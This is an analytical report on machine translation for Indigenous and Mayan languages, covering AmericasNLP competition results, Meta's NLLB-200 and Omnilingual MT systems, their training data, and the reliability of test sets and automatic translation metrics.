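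Differences in spelling and dialect lower scores more. Most of the Otomí training text is in the dialect of the Mezquital valley, while the test is in the Otomí of Ixtenco, which has its own spelling and, by the organisers' 2021 count, fewer than 100 elderly speakers. For a test sentence meaning "One child of the five died", the reference is *nā mehtzi bidû on ya qda*, and the Helsinki system produced *N'a ra bätsi bi du ko ya kut'a*. The translator who wrote the reference gave this output full marks for meaning and fluency, but its chrF score was 13.1.

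Rarámuri and Nahuatl have similar problems. The Rarámuri training sentences come from a 1976 dictionary whose dialect the organisers could not establish. Much of the Nahuatl training text uses colonial-period spelling, while the Nahuatl test is in a modern variety. The Quechua and Aymara training texts are much closer to their test texts.

The two groups differed from the start, because Meta's criteria favoured languages with a standard written form and a Wikipedia edition. Such languages are likely to have more text and more uniform spelling, so they would probably have scored higher in the competition even if Meta had never built NLLB-200.

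### A sentence in one word

In Nahuatl, *nechinnextiliah* is a complete sentence meaning "They show them to me". De Gibert and colleagues contrast it with *tetlanextiliah*, "They show things to people". Both words end in *nextiliah* ("they show to"), but the first begins with *nech* ("me") and *in* ("them"), and the second with *te* ("people") and *tla* ("things").

The English sentence uses five common words, which appear many thousands of times in a model's training data. A Nahuatl speaker instead builds a new form of the verb for each combination of participants. A single verb can have up to 108 forms (6 subject persons × 6 object persons × 3 tenses), not counting indirect objects, politeness or the ending for "go and do". Nahuatl has about 18,600 training pairs, so most forms of most verbs will never appear in them.

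Models split words into pieces, which should let them recombine *nech* and *in* with any verb. But NLLB-200's pieces come mostly from other languages, so it may split *nech* in the middle. The model must also put every piece in the right order, and a mistake in *nech* or *in* changes who is showing what to whom. A model that produced *tetlanextiliah* instead of *nechinnextiliah* would get the last nine of 15 letters right and receive a fair chrF score for a translation with the wrong meaning.

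The 2025 grammar exercises show that long words are much harder to work with than short ones. The best system got 17.5% of the Nahuatl answers right using hand-written rules, and no system based on a language model exceeded 3.3%. The Nahuatl exercises averaged 3.5 grammatical changes per sentence and 7.7 letters per word, compared with 1.1 changes and 4.7 letters for Yucatec Maya, so Yucatec translators probably face a milder version of the problem.

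Long words do not explain the gap between the two groups. Quechua, Aymara and Guarani also build words from many parts, but they score well. Words in the Bribri exercises average 3.4 letters, yet Bribri scores below all three.

### What general models could do by 2026

The 2026 competition was on image captioning rather than translation, but most of the methods were the same. The organisers' baseline generated a caption in Spanish, then translated it with Sheffield's fine-tuned NLLB-200. In *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026) replaced that translator with Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each caption, they retrieved up to 80 pairs with similar Spanish from the available parallel text and put them in the prompt, along with sample captions in the target language.

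They won overall, scoring 17.9 chrF++ on the test images for Bribri and 25.4 for Nahuatl, where the baseline's scores work out at about 7 and 9.5. The gains were small for Guarani (23.1 against about 20) and Wixarika (17.6 against about 17). They may also have used a better program to describe the images, so the gains may not come entirely from the translator.

Yucatec Maya has no baseline score, presumably because the Sheffield model had never been trained on a Mayan language. Dhawan and colleagues had no parallel corpus for it either, although Lou and colleagues had gathered more than 260,000 Yucatec pairs, mostly religious, two years earlier. Dhawan's team gave Gemini only 49 sample captions and scored 21.1.

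Under AmericasNLP's 2026 rules, human judges evaluated the five best entries. For Yucatec Maya, they gave first place to an entry by Lara and Raval (2026), described in *From Machine Translation to Image Captioning*, that asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for captions without showing it any examples. A general model came first in a Mayan language that neither NLLB-200 nor the competition's translators had covered. Still, Bui, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning*, call the task largely unsolved, because even the strongest systems' captions, though understandable, lacked detail and cultural knowledge.

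### Small projects, one large model and the limits of a contest

The competition's largest improvement came before NLLB-200 existed. In 2021 the Helsinki team beat the baseline by about 13 points on average. They collected and cleaned text from constitutions, Wikipedia and the Bible, added back-translations, and trained a modest model, first mostly on Spanish and English and then on an even mix of that and the Indigenous languages. Between 2021 and 2023 the best scores on the same ten languages rose by another 3.6 points on average. The abstract of the 2023 findings paper gives 9.64, which does not match the paper's own figures for each language. The 2021 baseline was so poor that the earlier gain looks larger by comparison.

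Native speakers confirmed some of the progress. In 2023 they rated 50 translations each for Bribri, Chatino and Otomí on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the original baseline's Bribri translations had scored 1, while most of the 2023 winner's scored between 2 and 4. Most of the Otomí translations still scored 1. The best Bribri system of 2024 did worse than its predecessor. It translated "I am finishing with my project for next week" as something like "I am working, finish, other weapon".

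The scores only partly support De Gibert and colleagues' view that translation into these languages has reached a plateau because data is limited. The 2025 baseline scored slightly lower than Sheffield's 2023 system on all 11 languages they share, and the best 2025 score into Quechua was 5.5 points below Barcelona's from the year before. A shortage of data cannot explain lower scores on the same test sentences. The number of teams had shrunk from eight to three, and nobody repeated Barcelona's work. Volunteers decide which languages receive attention each year, and a gain can disappear from the rankings when the volunteers behind it leave.

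The test is also narrow. For ten of the languages, it has used the same sentences since 2021, translated from a Spanish collection that was itself translated from English. A team can therefore tune its system to these sentences without making it more useful in a clinic or a market. In 2021 the organisers found no clear relationship between chrF and human ratings for the two languages they checked. They state that the systems are experiments and that nobody should use them for real-world problems.

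Even so, the small projects and the large model have depended on each other. Sheffield could not have won without NLLB-200. Nobody could have adapted NLLB-200 to Bribri, or noticed when its Bribri output got worse, without the sentences that translators and volunteers assembled. Lara and Raval trained another of their 2026 systems on the old competition data before teaching it to write captions, and found this step important. A K'iche' developer can download the same large models but has no comparable collection of text and test sentences that other teams keep expanding.

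## Meta's 2026 system for 1,600 languages

On 17 March 2026 Meta presented Omnilingual Machine Translation (OMT), a system that translates more than 1,600 languages, including K'iche' and other Mayan languages missing from NLLB-200. Slator's *Meta Targets 1,600 Languages in AI Translation* (2026), a trade-press report, describes the release as part of a shift from nominally adding languages to translating them reliably. That shift is so far only partial for the Mayan languages.

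Meta built two kinds of model. OMT-LLaMA is the company's general language model, Llama 3, with further training on translation. It comes in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and can translate into more than 1,000 languages. OMT-NLLB has 3 billion parameters, with one component that processes the source sentence and another that generates the translation. It can translate from about 1,600 languages but into only about 250.

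The figure of 1,600 depends largely on Bible text, which the team can use to test 1,561 language varieties. The team's other two test sets together cover fewer than 500, and most of those are also in the Bible set.

### Scripture, web pages and partners' text

Bible translations exist in more than 2,000 languages, many under permissive licences, and their numbered chapters and verses make them easy to align. The table shows the approximate sizes of the main training sources listed in *Omnilingual MT*.

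| Source | Sentences or entries | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 600 million | 1,600 |
| PanLex, a collection of dictionaries | 2 billion | 1,000 |
| Text like that used for NLLB-200 | 500 million | 200 |
| Public translation collections, including the AmericasNLP data | 55 million | 500 |
| Collections for one language or a few related ones | 8 million | 100 |
| Back-translated text | 135 million | more than 2,000 |
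| Monolingual web pages | 20 million | more than 2,000 |
| Monolingual PDF files | 5 million | 1,700 |

A complete Bible has only about 31,000 verses, so the 600 million presumably counts each verse many times, paired with its translations in different languages. The team considers the Bible's old, formal language acceptable for teaching a model to understand, but expects a model that writes this way to sound unnatural and make mistakes. The other sources are meant to offset this.

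The PDF files could matter for Mayan languages, because much of the text in these languages exists only as PDFs. The team sorted both web pages and PDFs by language with GlotLID, which recognises 1,880 languages. GlotLID is less confident about small languages even when the text is clean, so the team ran it on Bible verses to set a separate confidence cut-off for each language. This keeps more text than a single cut-off would, but it may still discard everyday writing that mixes K'iche' with Spanish, as MADLAD-400's filters may have done.

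For back-translation, NLLB-200 handled the languages it covers. For the others, the engineers used an early version of OMT-LLaMA that had already trained on web text and on the Bible in more than 1,700 languages. They then used an encoder, as in the mining for NLLB-200, to compare each sentence x with its machine translation y, and kept the pair if

cos(x, y) ≥ μ

where μ is the average similarity between correctly matched Bible verses. They also tried a looser and a stricter limit, one standard deviation below and above μ. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding text filtered at μ raised the average chrF++ for the languages with the least data from 20.0 to 24.3 when translating into them, and from 38.2 to 41.3 when translating out of them. In a second trial, on the proportion of artificial text, translation out of these languages was best when it made up a fifth of the training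 mix and worsened beyond that. The trials used FLORES+, the extended version of Meta's 2022 test set, which contained no Mayan language.

OMT-NLLB also learned from monolingual text. Its encoder turns a sentence into numbers, and its decoder practises reconstructing the sentence from them. An English sentence with the same meaning produces nearly identical numbers, so a decoder that can reconstruct sentences in a language can also translate into it from English. Translation scores improved for 105 of the 114 languages for which the engineers added monolingual text, and the average gain was 5.2 points on chrF++.

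The engineers also changed how the model splits words into pieces, because unhelpful splits had probably hurt K'iche' in earlier models. They doubled Llama's vocabulary to 256,000 pieces, choosing the new ones from text in about 1,500 languages, and revised the splitting rule to handle accents and other marks better. The average sentence in FLORES+ then took 45 pieces instead of 81. In a trial with the smallest model, the larger vocabulary raised the average chrF++ for translation out of English from 17.8 to 22.5.

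Communities and institutions also supplied text through the Language Technology Partner Program, which Meta announced in February 2025 to extend AI to underserved languages. The team was able to use 18 partner collections with about 1.4 million sentence pairs. It calls this data extremely valuable but describes the collections only as a total, so readers cannot tell whether any partner contributed Mayan text, or on what terms Meta holds it. The team also says that its account of the data is not exhaustive and that the current version misses many relevant sources, so it is unclear whether the Mayan dictionary sentences from 2024 are among them.

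### New sentences, translated from Spanish

Meta paid for another source, MeDLEy, to widen the range of topics and grammar. Linguists wrote 605 short paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences, in English, Mandarin, Spanish, Russian and German. The paragraphs include stories, dialogues, casual remarks, factual text and conversations with a chatbot. Some describe scenes that have no counterpart in scripture, such as a man asking a chatbot what to take to dinner with his partner's parents, or another man waiting for a slow civil servant at a university office.

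With so few sentences, the linguists wanted each to cover as much grammar as possible. They listed 61 features, such as the past tense, commands and polite forms, and wrote each paragraph around a random combination of four or five. The method relies on translation to bring out grammar that the linguists do not know. For "in my house", English uses a preposition and Marathi, an Indian language, adds an ending to the noun, so translating the phrase yields an example of that ending.

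The team followed ten grammatical features through translations between Spanish, English and Russian. The translations always kept commands, but they kept the dative case, which marks a recipient, in only 22% to 60% of instances, depending on the route. The team did not run this check on a low-resource language. It also acknowledges that MeDLEy targets features common to many languages, so it may miss constructions peculiar to one language.

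Professional translators put the paragraphs into 109 low-resource languages, working from whichever of eight widely spoken languages suited them. Each paragraph came with notes on context. An Indonesian translator, for example, needs to know whether an English "we" includes the listener, because Indonesian has separate words for the two meanings (*kita* and *kami*). Meta barred the translators from using machine translation.

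A translator of K'iche' can therefore work from Spanish, which the team gives as an example of a better pairing than English. The team reasons that in many communities, young people move to cities for work and study, where they learn English but lose some command of the local language. The people who speak that language best are usually older, and their second language is their country's official one. In the team's experience, agencies that relied only on English delivered poorer translations at higher cost and failed to complete much of the work. Translators were easier to find when they could work from Spanish, French, Indonesian or Swahili.

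In 2022, Meta's agencies wanted translators fluent in English. Working from Spanish instead adds steps, because the linguists' Russian paragraphs were translated into English and then into Spanish before a K'iche' translator saw them.

Meta fine-tuned NLLB-200 on MeDLEy for five African languages that the model already covered. Its average chrF++ score rose from 39.4 to 43.4 for translation into English but fell from 31.8 to 30.6 for translation out of English. A version of Llama 3 with little ability in these languages improved in both directions, from 14.5 to 23.2 into English and from 8.5 to 22.3 out of English. The team expects larger gains for NLLB-200 in the 79 MeDLEy languages it does not cover, but lacked the test data to show this.

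### The seven Mayan languages

An appendix to *Omnilingual MT* lists which languages received new text. Seven are Mayan.

| Language | New training sentences | New test sentences | Human ratings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| K'iche' | yes | yes | no |
| Q'eqchi' | yes | yes | no |
| Mam | yes | yes | no |
| Tzeltal | yes | yes | no |
| Yucatec Maya | yes | yes | no |
| Tzotzil | yes | no | yes |
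| Kaqchikel | no | yes | no |

The training sentences are the MeDLEy translations, and the test sentences come from BOUQuET, a new Meta benchmark. The appendix lists K'iche' as a Mayan language but gives it the code *que*, which means Quechua in the international standard. This is probably a mistake in the table, since the code is correct elsewhere in the paper. If the data contained the same mistake, software would treat K'iche' sentences as Quechua.

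The six languages with training sentences have close to the amount that helped most in Lou and colleagues' 2024 experiment with dictionary sentences. MeDLEy's paragraphs are longer and more varied than dictionary examples, so they may help more with real messages.

The other two dozen or so Mayan languages received nothing new. Ixil, Achi, Q'anjob'al, Tz'utujil and Itza' depend on whatever scripture, dictionary entries and web pages the engineers found. Kaqchikel has test sentences but no MeDLEy text, so Meta can measure how well its models translate the language without that text.

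### Five levels of resources

Nearly every language in the new system would count as low-resource under NLLB-200's cutoff of a million sentence pairs, so the team now divides languages into five levels. The right-hand column shows the number of varieties in its Bible test.

| Level | Parallel sentences | Varieties in the Bible test |
|---|---|---|
| High | more than 50 million | 25 |
| Mid | 1 million to 50 million | 71 |
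| Low | 40,000 to 1 million | 172 |
| Extremely low | 1,000 to 40,000 | 1,289 |
| Zero | fewer than 1,000 | 4 |

The limits of one million and 40,000 pairs come from a curve the team fitted to OMT-LLaMA's translation quality on the Bible test, plotted against the amount of parallel text for each language. Quality shifted clearly at about those two amounts. The lower one corresponds roughly to one Bible and at least one other source, and more than four-fifths of the varieties in the test have fewer pairs than that.

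Judging by the sentence pairs that Lou and colleagues collected, K'iche', Q'eqchi', Mam and Kaqchikel each have more than 40,000, while Ixil has far fewer. With the same data, K'iche' would have been classed as very low-resource on the 2022 scale but is low-resource on the new one.

The model translates a few languages well despite having almost no parallel text for them, probably because they closely resemble a major language. It translates others badly even with more than a million translation pairs. The team suspects that the data is poor or narrow, that the model splits the script into too many pieces, or that text was labeled as the wrong language.

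The shift at 40,000 pairs also concerns quality on scripture, and everyday language may not follow the same pattern. Lou and colleagues' small model had three times that many pairs for Mam, nearly all religious, and still failed on everyday sentences. A community that has reached 40,000 pairs with a Bible and religious magazines cannot assume that a model will handle a conversation at a clinic.

### Understanding a language and producing it

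Like earlier systems, OMT translates out of small languages better than into them. Meta's team measured both directions and calls this gap the generation bottleneck.

To test understanding, the team had the models translate the Gospel of John into English from 1,560 languages. It had kept this gospel out of training because it differs most from the other three. Nobody could find human judges for so many languages, so the team estimated translation quality with Google's MetricX program. It then converted the estimates to a five-point human scale, using a curve fitted to translations that people had already rated. On this scale, 1 means that the translation is unrelated to the original or unintelligible, 3 that it is mostly equivalent, and 5 that it is fully equivalent. The team treats an average above 2.5 as passable, meaning that the translation usually conveys the core of a sentence.

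| Model | Languages at 2.5 or above | Languages at 3.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA, 8 billion parameters | 440 | about 130 |
| OMT-NLLB | 416 | about 130 |
| NLLB-200 | 221 | about 130 |

The number of languages at a passable level has doubled since 2022, but the number at a good level has hardly changed. The team's own estimate of 440 languages is 28% of those tested, which does not support its conclusion that its models are close to solving the understanding part of translation for the 1,600 languages. Elsewhere in *Omnilingual MT*, the team says more cautiously that it is far from solving translation for small languages.

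Even the figure of 440 may be too high. The English Gospel of John is among the most widely reproduced texts, and the team accepts that models have probably been trained on the whole Bible. A model that recognises a few names and words in a K'iche' verse might reproduce the English verse from memory, which it could not do with a text message.

To test how well the models write in each language, the team had them translate the same gospel from English into the 1,560 languages. Every model sometimes wrote in the wrong language, so the team multiplied most of its quality scores by GlotLID's confidence that the output was in the right one. When the languages were ranked from best to worst, other models' scores fell to near-random levels after 300 to 400 languages, while OMT's stayed above that level for about 1,200.

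Meta's claim to translate into about 1,200 languages is based on scoring above random, which is a low bar. Such a score shows that the output has something in common with the reference translation, but a reader might still find it useless. The team says that none of its automatic measures can judge grammar or naturalness in these languages, so it does not know how many of the translations are good enough. It also made little effort to find the best instructions for the rival models.

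The choice of text probably raises OMT's scores here too. About 30% of the verses in John closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible, which the models did train on, and all the biblical vocabulary is familiar. The gap between understanding and producing extremely low-resource languages remains on Meta's newer everyday sentences, where the 8-billion-parameter model averages 27.6 chrF++ when translating out of these languages and 18.8 when translating into them.

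### What human raters found

Human raters evaluated translations in 57 directions (pairs of a source and a target language) covering 80 language varieties. For each direction, three raters scored up to 854 sentences from an OMT system and from the strongest competing system. Translations into small languages improved most.

| Direction | Number of directions | OMT, average | Rival, average |
|---|---|---|---|
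| Between better-resourced languages | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| From a better-resourced into a low-resource language | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| From a low-resource into a better-resourced language | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Between low-resource languages | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| All | 57 | 3.38 | 2.67 |

Better-resourced here means at least a million sentence pairs. OMT scored higher in 44 of the 57 directions and was never more than 0.3 points behind. The team describes the overall change as going from "useless" to "useful" for many directions, and about halfway to a really good score of 4. This is the best evidence that the project improved translation, because the sentences did not come from the Bible and people judged the translations.

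Slator calls the evaluation small-scale, and its design also raises the averages. The team stopped rating several translation directions in which more than 80% of the first translations from both systems received the lowest mark, and left those directions out of the results. The averages of 3.38 and 2.67 therefore cover only directions in which at least one system produced something meaningful. In a few directions, the "OMT" system was the standard 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, given example translations from Meta's database. The rivals were all models that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma 3 and MADLAD-400, so the results do not show how OMT compares with commercial models like GPT-5.5, which came first for Yucatec Maya captions at AmericasNLP in 2026.

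The only direction involving a Mayan language was from Spanish into Tzotzil, which is spoken in Chiapas, and most of both systems' output in that direction received the lowest mark. The same happened in translations from Hausa into Central Kanuri, a West African language, and from Purepecha, a Mexican language, into Spanish.

The Tzotzil result is discouraging because the language had a comparatively large amount of text. It is one of MeDLEy's languages, and Google's MADLAD-400 had more text in it than in any other Mayan language except Yucatec Maya. The team offers no explanation. Dialect may have contributed if the scripture, the MeDLEy translations and the raters represented different towns, as happened with Otomí at AmericasNLP. Spanish into Alacatlatzala Mixtec, another Mexican language with MeDLEy text, was among the directions that improved most, so new sentences and a Spanish pivot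 can work. K'iche' and Q'eqchi' output may not be as poor as Tzotzil, but no human ratings show that it is better.

### Adapting the model to hard languages

The team also tested how much a developer could improve OMT-LLaMA for particular languages. It chose 20 languages that the model handled badly, including Mam, Tzeltal and Yucatec Maya, and gathered existing parallel text for each. The datasets for these and five easier languages ranged from 11,000 examples for Ngambay, spoken in Chad, to 300,000 for Swahili.

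The engineers used this text for fine-tuning and for retrieval, which puts similar translated sentences in the prompt, as Dhawan and colleagues did for captions. The table gives average chrF++ scores on everyday sentences for the 20 languages.

| System | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama 3 | 9.4 | 20.7 |
| Standard Llama 3, with fine-tuning and retrieval | 20.1 | 27.9 |
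| OMT-LLaMA | 24.1 | 29.9 |
| OMT-LLaMA, with fine-tuning | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| OMT-LLaMA, with retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| OMT-LLaMA, with both | 29.3 | 36.7 |

Fine-tuning improved translation into the languages but slightly reduced scores for translation into English. The team hypothesizes that the fine-tuning data repeated the same English sentences too often, since a Bible verse or a MeDLEy paragraph appears once for each language. Retrieval mainly improved translation out of the languages. Standard Llama 3 with both methods still scored below OMT-LLaMA with neither, so the broad training on many languages mattered more than the later adaptation.

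Retrieval helps less when there are fewer examples to retrieve. In a separate test of OMT-LLaMA on 56 translation directions, retrieval added 2.3 points for directions with at least 30,000 examples and 0.5 points for those with fewer. Ixil would therefore gain less than Mam.

The published figures are averages, so it is unclear how much translation improved for Mam, Tzeltal or Yucatec Maya individually. The tests also covered only translation to and from English, while speakers of these languages mostly need Spanish. On its wider benchmark, the team found that translating into a regional language such as Spanish was often harder than translating into English.

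### Who can use it

A developer in Guatemala could apply these methods only with access to the model. *Omnilingual MT* is inconsistent about whether Meta is sharing it. In discussing the training data, the team excuses its incomplete description by saying "we are sharing the model". But in the conclusion, it lists only the BOUQuET test set and the human ratings as publicly available, and invites others to build models using its "recipes". Slator mentions Meta releasing datasets and tools, but not the translation models. Meta appears not to have released the models' weights, the parameter values needed to run or adapt them.

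Meta handled its speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages differently. In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), it announced the release of models, a collection of transcribed speech in 350 underserved languages, and a way for people to add a language with a few samples. Meta's download page (2025) lists several versions of the models. Speakers of a missing language can therefore add it to the speech recognition system, but apparently not to the translation system.

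Without the weights, outsiders cannot check Meta's results for Mayan languages, and no independent test of them seems to exist. Repeating the work would take more hardware than a university group or a language academy is likely to have, since the main stage of training OMT-LLaMA took up to 50,000 steps on 256 high-end graphics processors. Outsiders can still use the new test sentences to compare other models on K'iche', Q'eqchi', Mam, Kaqchikel, Tzeltal and Yucatec Maya.

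### From excluded to covered

In 2022 Meta chose languages from a list that did not include the Mayan family. In 2026 it considered any language with its own code in the international standard and included those for which it could find text. This change removed the main obstacles that K'iche' had probably faced in 2022. It also gave Bible translators great influence, since their work is the main reason most of the 1,600 languages were included. A variety without its own code, such as K'ub'ul, still cannot be included under its own name.

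For speakers, the practical difference is smaller than the change in the language list suggests. Six Mayan languages gained about 2,200 professionally translated sentences each, and six gained a test set. Only some of the Mayan translations have published human ratings, and most of the rated translations failed. In 2022, a K'iche' developer could download NLLB-200 and train it on K'iche'. The 2026 model was already trained on K'iche', but the developer apparently cannot download it.

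## How unequal translation quality is measured

Showing that a system serves Spanish speakers better than K'iche' speakers requires test sentences in both languages, a way to score the output, and a rule for combining hundreds of scores into a measure of inequality. All three are weaker for small languages than for large ones, so published gaps between languages reflect faulty test sentences and unreliable scores as well as bad translations.

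### Errors in the FLORES translations

*Languages Still Left Behind* examines whether the FLORES translations reach the score of 90 out of 100 that Meta required. One native speaker each of Asante Twi (from Ghana), Japanese, Jinghpaw (from northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani judged the first 50 sentences of FLORES+, the current edition.

The researchers found no full definition of the 90-point mark in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, so they devised their own:

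quality = (3C + 2m + M) / 3N

Here C is the number of correct sentences, m the number with minor errors, M the number with major errors and N the total. Sentences with critical errors, which make the text unfit for use, add nothing to the score. Jinghpaw's published score of 40 corresponds to one correct sentence, 21 with minor errors, 15 with major errors and 13 with critical errors: (3 + 42 + 15) / 150 = 0.40. A more lenient formula deducts 1, 5 or 10 points per error and divides by the number of words.

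| Language | Correct sentences, of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Quality | Quality by the lenient formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

Only Asante Twi scored above 90, and only under the lenient formula. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, someone tells people to move sideways and to organise the houses that block the way.

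Only one speaker judged each language, so some of the differences between languages may reflect how strict each speaker was. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling errors, but the speaker mainly objected to a missing invisible character between letters, and writers differ on its use. Strictness cannot explain why 13 of the 50 Jinghpaw sentences were unusable. The Japanese counts are inconsistent unless the speaker counted several cases per sentence, because the table lists 25 cases of untranslated text but only 16 sentences were faulty.

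In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues report that native speakers corrected 6% to 8% of the sentences they reviewed in Northern Sotho and Xitsonga and about a fifth in isiZulu. In Hausa they corrected 63% of one published half and 7% of the other, and the paper does not explain the difference. The researchers suspect that much of the Hausa was machine-translated, because several wrong word choices match those of Google Translate. For example, the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood is translated literally, with the Hausa for "planned" and "parents".

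Such errors distort any comparison between languages. A wrong reference lowers the score of a correct translation and raises the score of one that repeats its mistakes. Four languages are too few to show whether FLORES is generally worse for small languages, but a low FLORES score for Jinghpaw is only weak evidence that a model translates Jinghpaw poorly.

### English topics and real conversations

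Even a perfect translation of FLORES would be an odd test for most languages. Its sentences come from 842 articles in English-language Wikimedia projects, according to *GlotLID* (2023). The Jinghpaw speaker knew no widely accepted word for a tennis "net point", a "goal" in soccer or a "pit stop" in motor racing. Jinghpaw also has no native word for "spring", because the region does not have four seasons. The AI-TraLow project's translators will have to translate the same sentences when they put FLORES+ into K'iche' and Mam.

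In one experiment in *Languages Still Left Behind*, the researchers scored fake translations that contained only the names from each English sentence, followed by the word "dummy" 50 times. The average BLEU was 0.29. The researchers treat this as a serious flaw, but it is almost nothing on a scale of 0 to 100. Copied names could still matter when comparing two systems that both score close to zero.

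In the other, more worrying experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's NLLB-200, which covers Jinghpaw, on recorded folk tales and histories and on example sentences from a dictionary. They tested it on other stories from the same recordings, 222 sentences of dialogue from a language textbook, and FLORES+. The table shows BLEU scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

| Direction | Model | Stories | Dialogue | FLORES+ |
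|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into Jinghpaw | as released | 4.2 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Into Jinghpaw | fine-tuned | 12.3 | 22.8 | 3.7 |
| Into English | as released | 2.3 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| Into English | fine-tuned | 13.0 | 23.5 | 5.4 |

The gain on stories was predictable because the training and test stories came from the same collection. The model also improved on dialogue, which was new to it. A developer who chose between the two models by their FLORES+ scores would pick the one that is worse at conversation.

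### BOUQuET and the Bible

Meta has since built another test set, BOUQuET (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025). Linguists wrote its sentences in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, and then translated them into English. Egyptian Arabic was added later. The sentences form short paragraphs in eight domains: fiction, dialogue, social media posts, comments, how-to instructions, other web text, opinion pieces, and miscellaneous texts such as speeches and signs.

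BOUQuET's translators, like those of Meta's MeDLEy training sentences, receive notes on context and can translate from whichever source language suits them. Its sentences are also easier than those in FLORES. When Andrews and colleagues graded several text collections on the European scale for language learners, only Wikipedia had a considerable share of sentences at the highest level. They also measured how closely each test set resembles ordinary text in the eight domains. BOUQuET was slightly closer than FLORES-200 in all eight, with distances of 0.28 to 0.30 compared with 0.31 to 0.33.

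By early 2026, BOUQuET covered 275 language varieties from 56 families, including six Mayan languages. Volunteers translated it into 18 of these varieties, 16 of them through Mozilla's Common Voice project, and commercial agencies did the rest. Meta also relied on agencies for FLORES, so outside speakers would have to check samples of BOUQuET before anyone could call its translations more accurate than those in FLORES.

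Most languages are in neither BOUQuET nor FLORES+. *Omnilingual MT* classifies 1,318 of the varieties in its three test sets as extremely low-resource, and these two sets together cover at most 79 of them. The third, the Gospel of John, is the only test for the other 1,200 or more. Its advantage is that every language has the same verses, so researchers can compare two systems, or translation out of two languages, on identical content.

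A low score on a Bible translation test is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot translate a verse after training on the rest of the Bible is unlikely to translate everyday conversation well. A high score shows only that the model can translate scripture, as Lou and colleagues' results on everyday Mayan sentences suggest.

### How well scores agree with people

Researchers can check an automatic score by comparing it with human ratings of the same translations. Meta's Met-BOUQuET dataset has such ratings for 161 translation directions, including the 57 in Meta's comparison of OMT with rival systems. Each translation's rating is the median of three people's ratings. Raters could lower their rating if a sentence used the wrong register or clashed with the rest of its paragraph. In a trial on 14 directions, agreement between raters averaged 0.80, compared with 0.57 under Meta's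 previous rules, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The team measured agreement between scores and people with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of translations, and dᵢ is the difference between translation i's rank by human rating and its rank by automatic score. Suppose people rank five translations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a program ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

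The table gives the average correlation for four groups of directions. "High" here means a language with at least 50 million sentence pairs, and "low" means any other.

| Score | High to high | Low to high | High to low | Low to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| chrF++ | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| xCOMET | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| MetricX | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
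| BLASER 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

BLEU and chrF++ count words and characters that match a reference translation. The other three are neural networks that learned from human ratings to predict how good a translation is. They work much better than the counting metrics when the output is in a language such as English or Spanish. For translation between two low-resource languages, however, xCOMET does no better than chrF++, which takes very little computation. Meta's own BLASER 3 performs best everywhere, but it was trained partly on Met-BOUQuET ratings for many of the same translation directions, which gave it an advantage.

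These correlations look worse than they are for two reasons. First, they are calculated on single sentences, and some errors cancel out when researchers average over hundreds of them. Second, correlations tend to be low when nearly all the translations are bad, because there is little difference in quality to rank. French into Zarma, a language of Niger, and English into Plains Cree, spoken in Canada, had some of the lowest correlations, and the team notes that these sets contain very few good translations.

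Automatic scores have other weaknesses that do not cancel out. One study compared them with human ratings for Swedish, English, Italian and Romanian. In one Swedish sentence a cucumber grew bigger, but the English translation changed the cucumber to a tomato. Under the rating rules this translation deserves a 2 out of 5, but the automatic scores were higher because the rest of the sentence was right. The scores also missed errors of politeness and errors visible only in the context of the whole paragraph. If they overlook a wrong noun in English, they are unlikely to catch one in Mam.

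### Output in the wrong language

Models asked to translate into a small language often answer in a larger one. A K'iche' speaker who receives Spanish would call the translation a complete failure, but many neural metrics do not penalize it. These metrics compare meanings using lists of numbers, like those Meta used to mine sentence pairs, that depend little on the language of the text. Spanish output with the right meaning can therefore score like a good K'iche' translation. Providing a K'iche' reference translation does not fully solve this, because the metric also compares the reference by meaning.

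This is why Meta's team multiplied its scores by the probability GlotLID gave the requested language. If the requested language is K'iche' but the output is a fluent Spanish sentence that scores 0.8, and GlotLID gives K'iche' a probability of 0.05, the adjusted score is 0.04. The table shows how the correction changed agreement with human raters across all the translation directions tested.

| Score | Compares the output with | Correlation before | Correlation after |
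|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER 3 | original | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| xCOMET | original | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| MetricX | original and reference | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| chrF++ | reference | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The correction helps most when the program scores a translation without a reference. It makes chrF++ slightly worse, which already penalises Spanish output because Spanish and K'iche' words have different letters.

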